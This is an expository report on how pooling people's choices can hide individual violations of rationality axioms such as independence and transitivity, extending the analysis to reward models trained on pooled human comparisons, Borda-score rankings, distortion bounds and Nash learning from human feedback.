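Caliari and Petri describe the condition as a limit on how correlated the rational population's preferences can be. The two groups of diners both rank frogs' legs last, so they agree on two of the four menus, and an irrational population can match the data only if the split is 50/50. If the second group instead ranks frogs' legs first, steak second and chicken last, the groups never agree, and an irrational population can match the data if each group makes up between one third and two thirds of the diners. For any number of options, an irrational population can match the data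 if no more than a quarter of people hold any one ranking.

Longer lists of options make it even easier for a population without rational members to match a rational population's choice shares. With five options, such a population can come within 4 percentage points of any rational population's shares.

This result is less alarming than it sounds because the definition of irrationality is strict. The irrational people in Caliari and Petri's proof each depart from a consistent ranking on only one menu. Five options make 26 menus, so a person who follows one ranking on 25 of them can still count as irrational. The theorem shows that pooled data cannot exclude a population in which everyone departs from a consistent ranking at least once, but not that the data would look the same if everyone chose erratically.

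A person can also choose consistently from menus and still violate independence, so the theorem is not a result about expected utility. The same counting applies to expected utility, though, and more questions again allow more of the group to be violators. In an example constructed for this report, a group answers two common ratio pairs, and 75% choose the safer gamble in each of the four questions. At most half the group can violate expected utility on either pair. But one half could do so on the first pair, with equal numbers in each direction, and the other half could do the same on the second. Every member would then have violated expected utility once, even though the pooled shares are the same in all four questions.

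### Earlier versions in the theory of demand

Economists first studied this kind of cancellation in consumer markets. In a 1962 article, translated into Spanish as *Conducta irracional y teoría económica*, Gary Becker asked what would happen if households bought at random, with each equally likely to choose any combination of two goods that uses up its budget.

Suppose each household has 100 to spend and both goods cost 1. Households that choose at random buy 50 of each on average. The price of the first good then rises to 2, and every budget rises to 150 so that the old average purchase is still affordable. Households can now buy at most 75 of the first good or 150 of the second, and random choices average 37.5 of the first and 75 of the second. Demand for the more expensive good has fallen, as the textbook theory of rational consumers predicts.

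A single household needn't follow this pattern. It might buy 10 of the first good and 90 of the second before the change, and 60 and 30 afterwards. It could have afforded either combination both times, so no fixed preference explains the switch. But *A Quick Look at Becker's Irrational Consumer* (Peck 2006) says that mean choices satisfy the weak axiom of revealed preference, which forbids choosing one bundle when a second is affordable and then choosing the second when the first is affordable.

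Becker reached the same conclusion about households that change their purchases only when they have to. In the example, a household that had bought more than 50 of the first good can no longer afford its old purchases. If households were spread evenly along the old budget line, those forced to change had been buying an average of 75. Nobody can now buy more than 75, so their average almost has to fall. Becker concluded that economic theory is compatible with far more irrational behaviour than people had suspected. The result for households that choose at random depends on their choosing independently, because if they all copied one another, the market would be as erratic as a single household.

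Grandmont (1992), in *Transformations of the commodity space, behavioral heterogeneity, and the aggregation problem*, relied on differences between households instead of random choice. In his model, the more varied households' behaviour is, the less total spending on each good depends on prices. A shopper who spent a fixed sum on each good, whatever the prices, would satisfy the weak axiom, and greater variety makes the market behave more like that shopper. Caliari and Petri note that Grandmont's result doesn't require households to be rational.

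Economists disagree about whether the result in Grandmont's model comes from variety in households' demands. K. Hildenbrand argued that spreading out the model's parameters makes those demands more alike. Quah replied that this is not true in general, and that households' demands in Grandmont's model do differ in a reasonable sense.

Caliari and Petri credit Im and Rehbeck (2022) with pointing out that pooled purchases can pass a test of rationality even though some of the people behind them fail it. Im and Rehbeck call this a false acceptance. In a version with coffee and tea, coffee costs twice as much as tea on Monday, and tea costs twice as much as coffee on Tuesday. Half of the shoppers always buy more of whichever drink is more expensive, which violates the weak axiom, and the other half always buy more of the cheaper one.

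On both days, half the group buys more coffee than tea. The figures would be the same if half the group always preferred coffee and the other half always preferred tea. An analyst who assumes that everyone is rational would therefore infer these fixed preferences, although nobody in the group has them. Caliari and Petri warn that judgements about people's welfare can change completely depending on which explanation the analyst adopts.

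In this setting, a population can pass only if at least half of its members are rational, because each shopper who picks whichever drink is more expensive must be offset by a rational shopper who picks whichever is cheaper. In the common ratio test, by contrast, rational people don't affect the gap between A's share and C's. Only violators can offset other violators, and a population made up entirely of violators can pass.

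### If violations lean the same way

Thaler (2016), in *Behavioral Economics*, describes an old defence of rational models, which holds that people's errors are random and average zero, so they cancel out in the aggregate. Thaler considers this defence refuted because Kahneman and Tversky found errors in a predictable direction. Such errors are also a reason to doubt that pooling hides violations. If most violators choose A and D, too few choose B and C to cancel them, and the pooled shares will show a gap.

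One of Thaler's examples shows how visible a shared tendency can be. Participants faced two decisions at once. In the first, 84% preferred a sure gain of $240 to a 25% chance of winning $1,000. In the second, 87% preferred a 75% chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $750. At least 71% (84 + 87 − 100) must therefore have made both choices. Combined, these choices give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two rejected options would have given a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whether the person wins or loses. When a separate group saw the combined gambles side by side, everyone chose the better one.

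The objection is right that complete cancellation requires an even split between the two directions. But partial cancellation can hide a good deal. If a fraction f of the violators show the common ratio effect and the rest show the reverse, then

share choosing A − share choosing C = (2f − 1) × fraction of violators.

If three quarters of violators deviate in the same direction, the gap in the pooled shares is half the fraction of violators, and if 60% do, it is a fifth. If half of a group are violators, split 60 to 40, the gap would be 10 percentage points, which could be mistaken for sampling error in a study of modest size.

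A split like this occurred in one comparison from McGranaghan and colleagues' 2024 experiment, where 140 people's valuations leaned one way and 104 people's leaned the other. Together they make 244 departures from expected utility, but the net difference is only 36. Random error in the valuations must account for some of the departures.

The fraction of violators also depends on how people's answers to the two questions are correlated. Suppose half of people choose A and half choose C, and let φ be the correlation, across people, between choosing A and choosing C. It equals 1 if exactly the same people choose both, 0 if the two answers are independent, and −1 if everyone who chooses A also chooses D and everyone who chooses B also chooses C. The fraction of violators is then ½ × (1 − φ).

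| Correlation φ | Violators when both shares are 50% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 25% |
| 0 | 50% |
| −0.6 | 80% |
| −1 | 100% |

Half the group can therefore be violators if people's answers to the two questions are unrelated, as they would be if everyone tossed a coin for each question. For the pooled shares to hide more violators than that, the answers must be negatively correlated, so that people who play safe in the first question are especially likely to gamble in the second. In the example with 80% violators, only one in five of those who chose A also chose C, compared with four in five of those who chose B. That pattern is hard to reconcile with even moderately stable attitudes to risk. Shares of 50% and 50% could in principle come from a population made up entirely of violators, but a fraction of violators well above one half would need an unusual explanation.

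Caliari and Petri close by remarking that people with correlated mistakes can never produce rational pooled choices, but this applies only to populations with no rational members. Their calculations show that a minority who all make the same mistake can go unnoticed among rational people. Suppose the rational diners are spread evenly over all six rankings of the three dishes, and every irrational diner orders chicken from the full menu but steak when frogs' legs are unavailable. The pooled orders look rational if at most one diner in seven is irrational. The limit rises to one in three if some irrational diners make the opposite mistake and neither mistake is more than twice as common as the other.

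The one-in-seven result depends on a margin that the common ratio test doesn't have. In a rational population, removing frogs' legs from the menu should not reduce chicken's share and may increase it, because people who wanted frogs' legs now have to order something else. That increase can offset some mistakes in the other direction. Linearity requires the shares for A and C to be equal, so if 1% of a group show the common ratio effect and nobody shows the reverse, the shares differ by one percentage point.

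The strong test does have such a margin, because it requires only that the two shares be on the same side of one half. Suppose 55% of a group choose A and C, 30% choose A and D, and 15% choose B and D. Then 85% choose A and 55% choose C, so the group passes even though all the violations go in the same direction and therefore don't cancel.

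## What experiments that follow individuals have found

Pooled choice shares may give only a wide range for the number of people who violate independence, but experiments that keep each person's answers together can count them. These experiments find that many people violate independence, and in both directions, so pooled figures hide some of the violations. But many of these people also answer differently when they meet the same question again, so the count includes people who violated independence only by mistake.

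### How many people break independence

Dohmen and Gerasimou (2024), in *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility*, had 308 people in Britain and Germany choose from 15 menus of gambles, five times each, without feedback. Two of the menus tested independence. In the first, one gamble gave a 30% chance of 10 and a 45% chance of 20, in pounds or euros, and the other gave a 40% chance of 9 and a 35% chance of 24. The second menu halved all these chances. All four gambles were risky, so the choices could not reflect a preference for a sure thing. Participants could also decline to choose, at a cost of 0.50 if that menu later determined their payment.

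In the first round, 98 people (32%) broke independence. By the fifth, this had fallen to 76 (25%), although chance could account for the drop (p = 0.06). Over the same rounds, the number of people whose choices all fitted expected utility rose from 74 (24%) to 123 (40%), and the average decision time fell from 21 seconds to 8.

Random errors alone could produce these violation rates. Suppose everyone has expected-utility preferences but answers each question wrongly with probability e. A person then appears to violate independence when exactly one of the two answers is wrong, which happens with probability 2e(1 − e). An error rate of 20% gives 32% apparent violators, and a rate of 15% gives 25.5%.

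Some of the violations also came from people who declined to choose. In a separate analysis, Dohmen and Gerasimou combined each person's five answers to a menu and treated every gamble the person had picked at least once as acceptable. By this standard, 114 people (37%) broke independence. At least 18 of them always declined to choose between the halved gambles, which had awkward probabilities such as 17.5%, but chose between the originals at least once.

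The number of violators also depends on how many tests each person takes. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) gave 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, three tests of the independence axiom based on questions that had produced violations in earlier studies. Participants broke the axiom in 35% of tests. Among those who had said they wanted to follow it, 75% broke it at least once. If each test independently had a 35% chance of producing a violation, 73% of people would break the axiom at least once in three tests.

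### Violations in both directions

The 2026 experiment by McGranaghan and colleagues, with 2,102 participants, is more informative about direction. It joined the common ratio test to Allais's other example, which tests the common consequence effect. One of its illustrations uses five gambles:

- A pays $27 for sure.
- B pays $35 with a probability of 90%.
- B′ gives a 10% chance of playing B and otherwise pays $27, so it pays $35 with a probability of 9% and $27 with a probability of 90%.
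- C pays $27 with a probability of 10%.
- D pays $35 with a probability of 9%.

An expected-utility maximiser who prefers A to B also prefers A to B′ and C to D. Someone who picks A over B′ but D over C shows the common consequence effect.

For each comparison, participants named the size of the larger prize that would make the two options equally good. A higher answer means more caution, because the person needs a bigger prize to accept the riskier option. In one version, A was $15 for sure, B was a 50% chance of the larger prize and r was 0.2. The average answers were $38 for A against B, $29 for A against B′ and $33 for C against D. An expected-utility maximiser would give the same answer to all three. Participants were more cautious with A and B than with C and D, which is the common ratio effect. But they were less cautious with A and B′ than with C and D, which is the reverse of the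 common consequence effect.

This combination appeared in the averages across much of the range of probabilities. It was also the most common pattern among individuals, but it accounted for only 14.6% of responses. Each of the three comparisons between answers can be positive, zero or negative, and responses were spread widely across the 27 possible patterns. Only 21.0% showed both of Allais's effects in the standard direction, and only 28.9% did so even when the probabilities were close to those in the classic experiments.

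McGranaghan and colleagues asked some questions twice to estimate how much of this variety is real. If the errors in a person's two answers to the same question are unrelated, the covariance between those answers reflects only lasting differences between people. On that assumption, preferences explained 48% to 61% of the variation in single answers. Violations are revealed by the difference between a person's answers to two different questions, and preferences explained only 25% to 31% of the variation in that difference. The second range is lower because a generally cautious person names high prizes in both questions. Subtracting one answer from the other removes this shared caution but leaves the errors in both.

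One person's measured violation is therefore mostly noise, although some of it persists. Participants whose valuations leaned towards the common ratio effect were also more likely to choose A and D in later ordinary choices. When the researchers simulated preferences without the estimated noise, four patterns made up about 73% of the simulated preferences, compared with 44% of the raw responses. The simulation assumes that preferences follow a normal distribution, and it would count errors as preferences if people tended to repeat the same error.

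The direction of violations depends on the gambles as well as the people. In *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko reviewed 83 experiments on the common consequence effect from 30 studies and called the effect fragile. It was more likely to appear with large hypothetical prizes and with a middle prize close to the top one, and some designs tended to reverse it. The same group of people could therefore show a large gap in the pooled shares for one set of gambles and almost none for another.

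### Independence beside the other axioms

Allais-type tests assume that people obey the other axioms. In *Ever Since Allais*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2025) tested all the axioms together. They asked 168 undergraduates at Berkeley and UCLA to make 50 investment decisions each. In every decision, three outcomes were equally likely, and the student divided a budget among three securities. Each security paid one token if its outcome occurred and nothing otherwise, and the prices changed from one decision to the next.

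Some portfolios are mistakes whatever the buyer's attitude to risk. If one security costs 1 and another costs 2, buying 10 of the first and 20 of the second costs 50. Buying 20 of the first and 10 of the second gives the same chances of the same payoffs for 40, so a buyer who chooses the first portfolio wastes a fifth of the budget. That choice violates monotonicity, which requires people to prefer a gamble that improves their chances of higher payoffs.

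For each student, Dembo and colleagues calculated how far the budgets would have to shrink before the choices fitted a given theory. A score of 1 means a perfect fit, and 0.9 means that the budgets have to shrink by 10%. They compared expected utility with a weaker theory that requires only a complete and transitive ranking that respects monotonicity. Expected utility also requires independence. The average score was 0.875 for the weaker theory and 0.852 for expected utility. On average, then, budgets had to shrink by 12.5% to satisfy the weaker theory, and by only another 2.3 percentage points to satisfy independence as well.

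The departure from the weaker theory was larger than the extra departure from expected utility for 143 of the 168 students (85%). For 65 students (39%), expected utility fitted exactly as well as the weaker theory. The researchers also analysed 956 people who had made similar decisions with two equally likely outcomes. For 89% of them, the departure from the weaker theory was significantly larger than the extra departure from expected utility.

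A weak test could have produced this result, so Dembo and colleagues simulated people who always respected the weaker theory but otherwise chose at random. Only about a fifth of the simulated people scored above 0.9 for expected utility. The real students came closer to expected utility than the design alone would explain.

These results would be expected if most of the students maximised expected utility but made frequent errors. Random mistakes would lower the score for the weaker theory, and adding independence would then lower it only slightly more. But the probabilities in this experiment were always one third, so the students never faced a common ratio test. The task also seems to have made errors more likely. When Dohmen and Gerasimou offered a straightforward choice between a gamble and a plainly better one, only 7% of people ever took the worse one in the first round and 3% in the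 last. They suggest that the difference comes from how the two experiments presented the decisions.

Every student whose choices contained a cycle also contradicted themselves directly on at least one pair of portfolios. Stable intransitive preferences can produce a cycle over three or more portfolios without a direct contradiction between any two, so the students' errors did not look like such preferences either.

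### Sorting people by theory

In *Risk and Rationality*, Bruhin, Manai and Santos-Pinto (2021) asked whether prospect theory or salience theory describes the people who don't maximise expected utility. In prospect theory, people distort probabilities but judge each gamble separately. In salience theory, they concentrate on the outcomes where the two gambles differ most, so a gamble's value depends on the alternative.

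Their test used questions like Allais's choice between a 33% chance of 2,500 and a 34% chance of 2,400. If each gamble has its own draw, the first can pay 2,500 while the second pays nothing. If a single draw decides both, there is a 33% chance that they pay 2,500 and 2,400, a 1% chance that they pay nothing and 2,400, and a 66% chance that neither pays. The gambles then differ in the same ways as in Allais's other question, where both pay 2,400 in the 66% case. Salience theory therefore predicts the same choice in both questions, and so no violation of expected utility. Prospect theory predicts the same choices whether or not the draws are linked.

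Participants violated expected utility more than twice as often when the draws were separate, but they still did so when the draws were linked. These pooled results suggest that a typical person both distorts probabilities and concentrates on large differences. Bruhin and colleagues then fitted a finite mixture model, which divides the group into a fixed number of types, estimates how each type chooses and assigns each person to the type that fits best. Prospect theory fitted 38% of participants best, salience theory 34% and expected utility 28%. The pooled pattern therefore came largely from combining some people who distort probabilities with others who concentrate on large differences.

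The types predicted behaviour in questions that the researchers had not used to fit the model. People in the salience group were about 1.5 times as likely as other participants to choose one gamble but put a higher value on the alternative. The percentages still depend on the choice of three theories and on the model's assumptions about error. Expected utility fits the 28% better than the two rival theories do, but this doesn't show that they would pass every test of independence. The analysis also still pools people within each type, because it gives each type a single set of average parameters.

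### Whether violators stand by their choices

A person who violates independence may have meant to, or may regard it as a mistake once someone points it out. Nielsen and Rehbeck asked participants whether they wanted a choice made for them according to independence or preferred to make it themselves, and their answer could affect their payment. In the laboratory, 83% chose to have the rule applied. Only 14% did so for a deliberately absurd control rule, which reversed the preference whenever both gambles were mixed with a third.

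People who chose independence as a rule they wanted to follow were no better at following it. In an online version with 500 participants, they broke it in 42% of tests, compared with 39% for those who had not chosen it. The researchers then showed participants each conflict between a rule they had chosen and the gambles they had chosen. Participants could change their choice of gambles, drop the rule or leave the conflict as it was.

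| Rule in conflict with choices | Conflicts | Left as it was | Dropped the rule | Changed choices to fit | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence, laboratory | 96 | 47% | 16% | 34% | 3% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 40% | 24% | 31% | 5% |
| Control rule, online | 216 | 41% | 22% | 31% | 6% |

The participants themselves therefore considered about a third of the violations to be mistakes. The figure for transitivity in the laboratory was 66%. Nielsen and Rehbeck point out that people may find it harder to see how a rule about mixtures applies to their choices.

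The online results weaken even this modest finding. People changed their choices to fit the absurd control rule as often as to fit independence, so some may have deferred to whatever rule was on the screen. Scores on a short reasoning test also suggest deference. Among people with below-average scores, 36% changed their choices to fit independence and 17% dropped it. People with above-average scores were about equally likely to do either.

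### Pooling one person's own answers

An analyst who follows individuals avoids mixing different people's answers, but can still mix one person's answers to different kinds of question. A 2016 dispute in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* was about this problem. In *Economic irrationality is optimal during noisy decision making*, Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues (2016) reported three experiments in which people made intransitive choices. They argued that such choices can improve accuracy when noise in the brain disturbs a decision. Part of their evidence was that people violated weak stochastic transitivity, which requires that someone who picks X over Y at least half the time, and Y over Z at least half the time, also picks X over Z at least half the time.

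Clintin Davis-Stober and three colleagues objected in a letter that such violations may be artefacts of aggregation. According to the summary by Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues (2016) in *Reply to Davis-Stober et al*, Davis-Stober's group argued that the original analysis had combined different types of trial and that a model in which each option's value is unaffected by its rivals might explain the data.

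Combining trials could have this effect. If one person consistently ranked S, M and R as group 1 did in one type of trial, as group 2 did in another and as group 3 did in a third, her combined choices would form the same majority cycle as the three groups' combined choices.

Tsetsos and colleagues called the objection misleading and presented further evidence for their original findings. An analyst can check for such an artefact by analysing each type of trial separately, because a cycle caused only by combining the types would disappear.

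Michel Regenwetter and Maria Robinson argue more broadly against this kind of inference in *The construct-behavior gap in behavioral decision research* (2017). They criticise three common ways of testing a theory: counting the choices that fit its predictions across all people and questions, checking whether the majority choice on each question fits them, and counting the experimental comparisons that differ significantly in the predicted direction. With any of the three, researchers can attribute to individuals a pattern that exists only in the group.

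For example, suppose a theory holds that people give too much weight to small probabilities, and 60% of a group choose the long shot in each of three questions. The majority choice fits the theory every time. But people chose an average of only 1.8 long shots, so it is possible that nobody chose all three. As with averaged valuations, replication would not help, so Regenwetter and Robinson want researchers to state exactly how a theory about individuals translates into the choices an experiment records.

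### Students, traders and market prices

Most of this evidence comes from young, educated people choosing between modest sums of money with stated probabilities. Even McGranaghan and colleagues, who recruited online, limited their sample to people aged 18 to 31 to resemble the student groups in earlier studies. Experience with risk does not seem to remove violations entirely. In *A simple test of expected utility theory using professional traders*, List and Haigh (2005) gave an Allais test to students and to traders from the Chicago Board of Trade, and found some Allais-type behaviour in both groups.

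Market prices can be more consistent than the traders who set them. Suppose three people bid in auctions where the winner pays the second-highest bid. All three would pay 50 for a 50% chance of 100. By independence, each should then value a 50% chance of 50 and a 25% chance of 100 equally. The first bids 20 and 30 for these gambles, the second 30 and 20, and the third 25 for both. The second-highest bid is 25 in both auctions, and so is the average bid, so the prices satisfy independence although two of the three bidders violate it. Consistent prices are therefore no evidence that trading has made people consistent. To test that, an experimenter has to record each trader's bids before and after they gain experience of the market.

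### How well a few answers identify a violator

Short experiments can exaggerate the number of violators. Suppose 10% of a group truly prefer A and D, the other 90% have expected-utility preferences, and everyone picks the option they don't prefer 15% of the time. If each person answers the two common ratio questions once, 19% will choose A and D and another 12% will choose B and C. About 30% of the group will look like violators, three times the true figure. Of those who choose A and D, only 39% have that preference.

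The pooled shares in this example differ by 7 percentage points, which is much closer to the truth because slips in opposite directions cancel. Pooling can remove noise as well as hide violations. An experimenter who asks each question five times and takes each person's majority answer would find 14% apparent violators, and 80% of those who choose A and D would actually have that preference.

Repetition helps this much only if a person's errors are independent and equally likely each time. The participants in Dohmen and Gerasimou's experiment became more consistent as they went on, so their five answers do not meet this condition. The share who count as expected-utility maximisers also depends on how the analyst treats the answers. If one ranking, with ties allowed, has to account for all five rounds, only 17% qualify, which is lower than in any single round.

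A person's consistency on one day may also be a poor guide to their consistency on another. Nitsch and colleagues (2022) found that measures of individual rationality had low reliability in eight datasets with more than 1,600 participants in total. In Dembo and colleagues' data, scores averaged over random halves of a student's 50 decisions correlate at 0.97 or higher with the score from all 50. This doesn't show that a student would score similarly in another session, because each half is part of the full set and comes from the same session.

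## What a reward model learns from pooled comparisons

Experimenters test independence by asking people about gambles, and they learn the most when they keep each person's answers together. Developers who train reward models usually do neither, so the comparisons they collect seldom test independence. Those comparisons can still contain other patterns that no single score can reproduce.

### How violations become poor fit

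Raters sometimes judge texts about gambles, such as financial advice. Suppose most prefer advice to take a sure $3,000 over advice to take an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer advice to take a 20% chance of $4,000 over advice to take a 25% chance of $3,000. This pattern is called the common ratio effect. A reward model can match both majorities because it gives each of the four texts its own score. The effect disappears only later, when training maximises the expected score and so imposes the independence axiom.

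Cycles cause a problem earlier, when the developer fits the scores. If X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each by two to one, a Bradley–Terry model can match those rates only if the score gap is 0.69 at every step, which adds up to 2.08 around the loop. But the gaps between any set of scores add up to zero around a loop. The best fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts an even split every time. Its average loss is 0.693 per comparison, compared with 0.637 for a model that could predict a two-thirds chance for each majority choice.

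*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) divides this kind of excess loss into two parts. The first arises because the reward model's internal description of a text is too coarse to distinguish some responses. The second, called the agreement cost, arises because no scores can match the pooled comparisons between the responses the model does distinguish. A more detailed description reduces the first part but can increase the second, because the scores then have to fit more comparisons. In tests on ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and judgments of chatbot dialogues, the total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

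Dong and colleagues derived the comparisons in the joke and sushi data from each person's own ratings or rankings, so no individual could have contributed a cycle. Any loss that remains once every item has its own score must therefore come from disagreement between people. In ordinary rater data, individuals might also have cyclic preferences, and the loss would look the same. A high loss shows that one set of scores doesn't fit, but not whether pooling created the violation.

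### Why the scores follow win rates

Training can still produce a ranking when the reward model fits the data poorly. In an invented example, 60% of raters rank three responses X, Y, Z, and the other 40% rank them Y, Z, X. Nobody makes errors, and every pair is equally common in the data.

| | Against X | Against Y | Against Z | Borda score | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.00 |
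| Y | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 0.31 |
| Z | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | −1.24 |

X beats each of the others by 60 to 40, but Y gets the highest fitted score. The model predicts that 58% of raters will prefer Y to X, but only 40% do. The fitted scores rank the responses in the same order as their Borda scores, which are their average win rates against the other responses.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved this result for reward models trained on comparisons from people whose preferences differ. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof and traces the central equation to work on tournaments that Ernst Zermelo published in 1929.

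The proof starts with what happens to the loss when training raises one response's score slightly. On each comparison that involves the response, the loss changes in proportion to the predicted probability of a win minus the actual win rate. At the best fit, a small change to the score no longer helps, so these differences must average zero. For every response y,

Borda score of y = average over opponents z of 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(z)))).

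For Y in the table, the model predicts win rates of 58% against X and 82% against Z. Both are wrong by about 18 percentage points, but they average 70%, which is Y's actual win rate.

The right-hand side of the equation increases with r(y). If every response faces the same mix of opponents, this side is also the same function of r(y) for every response. One response therefore has a higher fitted score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score. The argument doesn't use the raters' utilities.

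The result holds only if the developer draws the two responses in each pair independently from the same distribution. Borda scores then weight each opponent by how often it appears and count a response paired with itself as a tie. If the pairs are not independent, some responses may face mostly weak opponents and others mostly strong ones. Each response's fitted average win probability still matches its observed win rate, but a higher win rate no longer guarantees a higher score.

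Even with independent draws, the mix of opponents affects the ranking. In the example, Y overtakes X because it beats Z so easily. When X and Y are equally common, X gets the higher score if Z makes up less than a fifth of the sampled responses, and Y does if Z is more common than that, even if no rater changes their mind. Language models often word the same answer in several ways, and each paraphrase of Z counts as another opponent. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses from crowded regions, but the developer has to decide which responses count as close.

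Some developers record only the majority's choice on each pair before they fit the scores. According to Halpern and colleagues, this replaces the Borda ranking with the Copeland ranking, which orders responses by how many others they beat by majority. X would then come first with two wins, followed by Y with one and Z with none.

Borda scores also give raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% who like X best pretended to prefer Z to Y, Y's Borda score would fall from 70% to 40%, and X would come first.

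The next stage of training can turn a small gap in scores into a large change in behaviour. Under the objective that Rawat describes, the best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by a factor proportional to exp(score/λ), where λ is the weight on the divergence penalty. If λ is 0.1, a model that initially wrote X and Y equally often would end up writing Y about 21 times as often as X, although most raters prefer X.

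The theorem also assumes unlimited data and a model that can score each response independently of the others. A real reward model uses the same parameters for all responses, so raising one score changes others. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that reward models with a simple linear form can rank a response above one that every rater prefers, an error that can't occur in an unrestricted Bradley–Terry fit.

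### How much average utility is lost

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a response's Borda score equals the average, across raters, of the fraction of responses each rater likes less. The score therefore counts mild and strong preferences equally. In their example, an AI assistant advises students on college admissions, and most of its users come from high-income families. These users slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students.

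Suppose 80% of the users have high incomes, and that including the information lowers utility by 1 unit for each of them and raises it by 10 units for each of the others. Including it would raise average utility by 1.2 units. But 80% of the comparisons favor the response without it, so the reward model gives the response with it a lower score.

A reward model's scores can disagree with average utility even when the majority's preferences agree with it. Suppose the 60% who rank X first in the earlier example have utilities of 1 for X, 0.1 for Y and 0 for Z, while the others have 0, 1 and 0.9. The average utilities are 0.60, 0.46 and 0.36, in the same order as the majority's preferences, but Y still gets the highest score. If the first group's utility for Y is 0.9 instead, Y has the highest average, at 0.94. Every comparison stays the same, so a method that uses only comparisons can't distinguish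 the two cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no such method can determine, in general, which response has the higher average utility.

They also find that fitted scores rank responses by average utility if raters' departures from the average are independent from one response to the next and follow the same distribution for each, and some mild further conditions hold. The Pell Grant example violates the same-distribution condition because people disagree far more strongly about one response than about the other.

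Siththaranjan and colleagues used a dataset of paired chatbot responses published by Anthropic to test the effect of mixing standards. Raters had judged half of the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The test prompts were jailbreaks, which are designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained on the helpfulness half preferred the harmful answer for 52% of these prompts, one trained on the harmlessness half for 4%, and one trained on both for 25%. They then trained a model to estimate a range of scores for each response. When they judged responses by the bottom of the range, which penalises responses that divide the raters, the figure fell from 25% to 13%.

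Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much average utility can be lost. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and can be compared between people. They also assume that each person chooses with random error, with the log-odds of preferring one response to another equal to β times the difference between that person's utilities for the two. A method's distortion is the highest average utility available divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case over all populations.

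If each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

For β = 5, someone comparing a response worth 1 with a response worth 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time, and the limit is about 2.5. The following example, an original calculation based on the paper's proof, comes close to that limit. About 9.2% of people get a utility of 1 from one special response and 0 from all others. The rest get 0 from the special response and 0.04 from each of the others. Every comparison then splits evenly, so the data don't distinguish the special response from the others, even though its average utility is 0.092, about 2.5 times their average of 0.036.

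A policy that maximises the fitted score has a distortion between this limit and its square, or between 2.5 and 6.4 for β = 5. In practice, the policy also has to stay close to its starting model. Distortion can then grow exponentially with β, and it may have no upper limit if the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently. Direct preference optimization has the same weakness in this analysis.

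The exponential result depends on a mismatch between the responses that raters compare and those that the policy can write. In the example with X, Y and Z, suppose Z is common in the training data but the starting model hardly ever writes it. The policy is then choosing between X and Y, so the wins over Z that give Y its high score are irrelevant. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether the loss can be as severe when the two sets of responses match.

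These are worst cases over invented populations, so they don't estimate how much average utility current systems lose. But they show that more careful raters don't necessarily improve the guarantee. The limits rise with β because random errors give information about how strong a preference is. A rater who never makes errors chooses the same way whether the difference is small or large.

### How often majorities form a cycle

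Borda scores can disagree with majorities even when the majorities are consistent. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove that, barring ties, some set of scores agrees with every majority if and only if there is no majority cycle. In any longer cycle, some three of the responses also form a cycle, so checking every set of three is enough.

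Three responses can be ranked in six ways. Liu and colleagues drew the share of raters holding each ranking at random, with every division of the population equally likely, and found a cycle in about 6% of cases. They also prove that if at least three raters rank n responses at random, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows. This holds even when some responses are more popular than others, as long as the differences in popularity stay within fixed limits.

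Most sets of three responses can be free of cycles even when the full set of responses contains some. Ten responses form 120 sets of three. If 6% of those were cyclic, there would be about seven cycles, so no ranking could agree with every majority, but the other 113 sets would have no cycle. Cycles are also rarer when raters share opinions than when their rankings are random, and real raters agree about many responses, such as those that are plainly wrong or badly written. Even in the snack choices that Si analysed, few sets of three contained a cycle, although people have much less reason to agree about snacks than about a wrong answer to a factual question. Liu and colleagues' percentages come from theory and simulation, so they don't measure how common cycles are in the data that companies use.

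### Modelling each pair directly

A model that takes two responses and estimates the probability that a rater prefers the first can represent a cycle. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, train such a model and look for a policy whose responses win at least half the time on average against those of any other policy. This is the Nash equilibrium of a game between two policies, where neither can raise its average win rate by changing its responses alone.

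If one response beats every other by majority, the equilibrium policy always chooses it, so in the earlier example it would choose X. If no response does, the policy randomises. In a three-response cycle where each majority is two thirds, it chooses each response a third of the time.

One advantage of this method is that its output changes little when raters' preferences shift slightly. Suppose 35% of raters rank three responses X, Y, Z from best to worst, 33% rank them Y, Z, X, and 32% rank them Z, X, Y. A policy that maximises the fitted score without a divergence penalty always writes X. If the first two groups swap sizes, it always writes Y. The equilibrium policy writes X, Y and Z with probabilities of 36%, 30% and 34% before the swap and 36%, 34% and 30% after it.

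Munos and colleagues add that a pairwise model depends much less on which responses the developer sampled than a reward model does, because it estimates each comparison separately. Gölz and colleagues prove that the method also achieves the lowest possible distortion, about β/2 for large β, even when the policy must stay close to its starting model.

It is hard to decide whether a pooled cycle is a preference worth respecting. The majorities are real, and any fixed ranking overrules at least one of them. But if the raters are each consistent, none of them holds the cyclic preference. If a model chose among the three answers at random with equal probability, a user who always prefers X to Y and Y to Z would get their best answer a third of the time and their worst just as often. Randomising spreads the outcomes among people who disagree without identifying who wants which answer.

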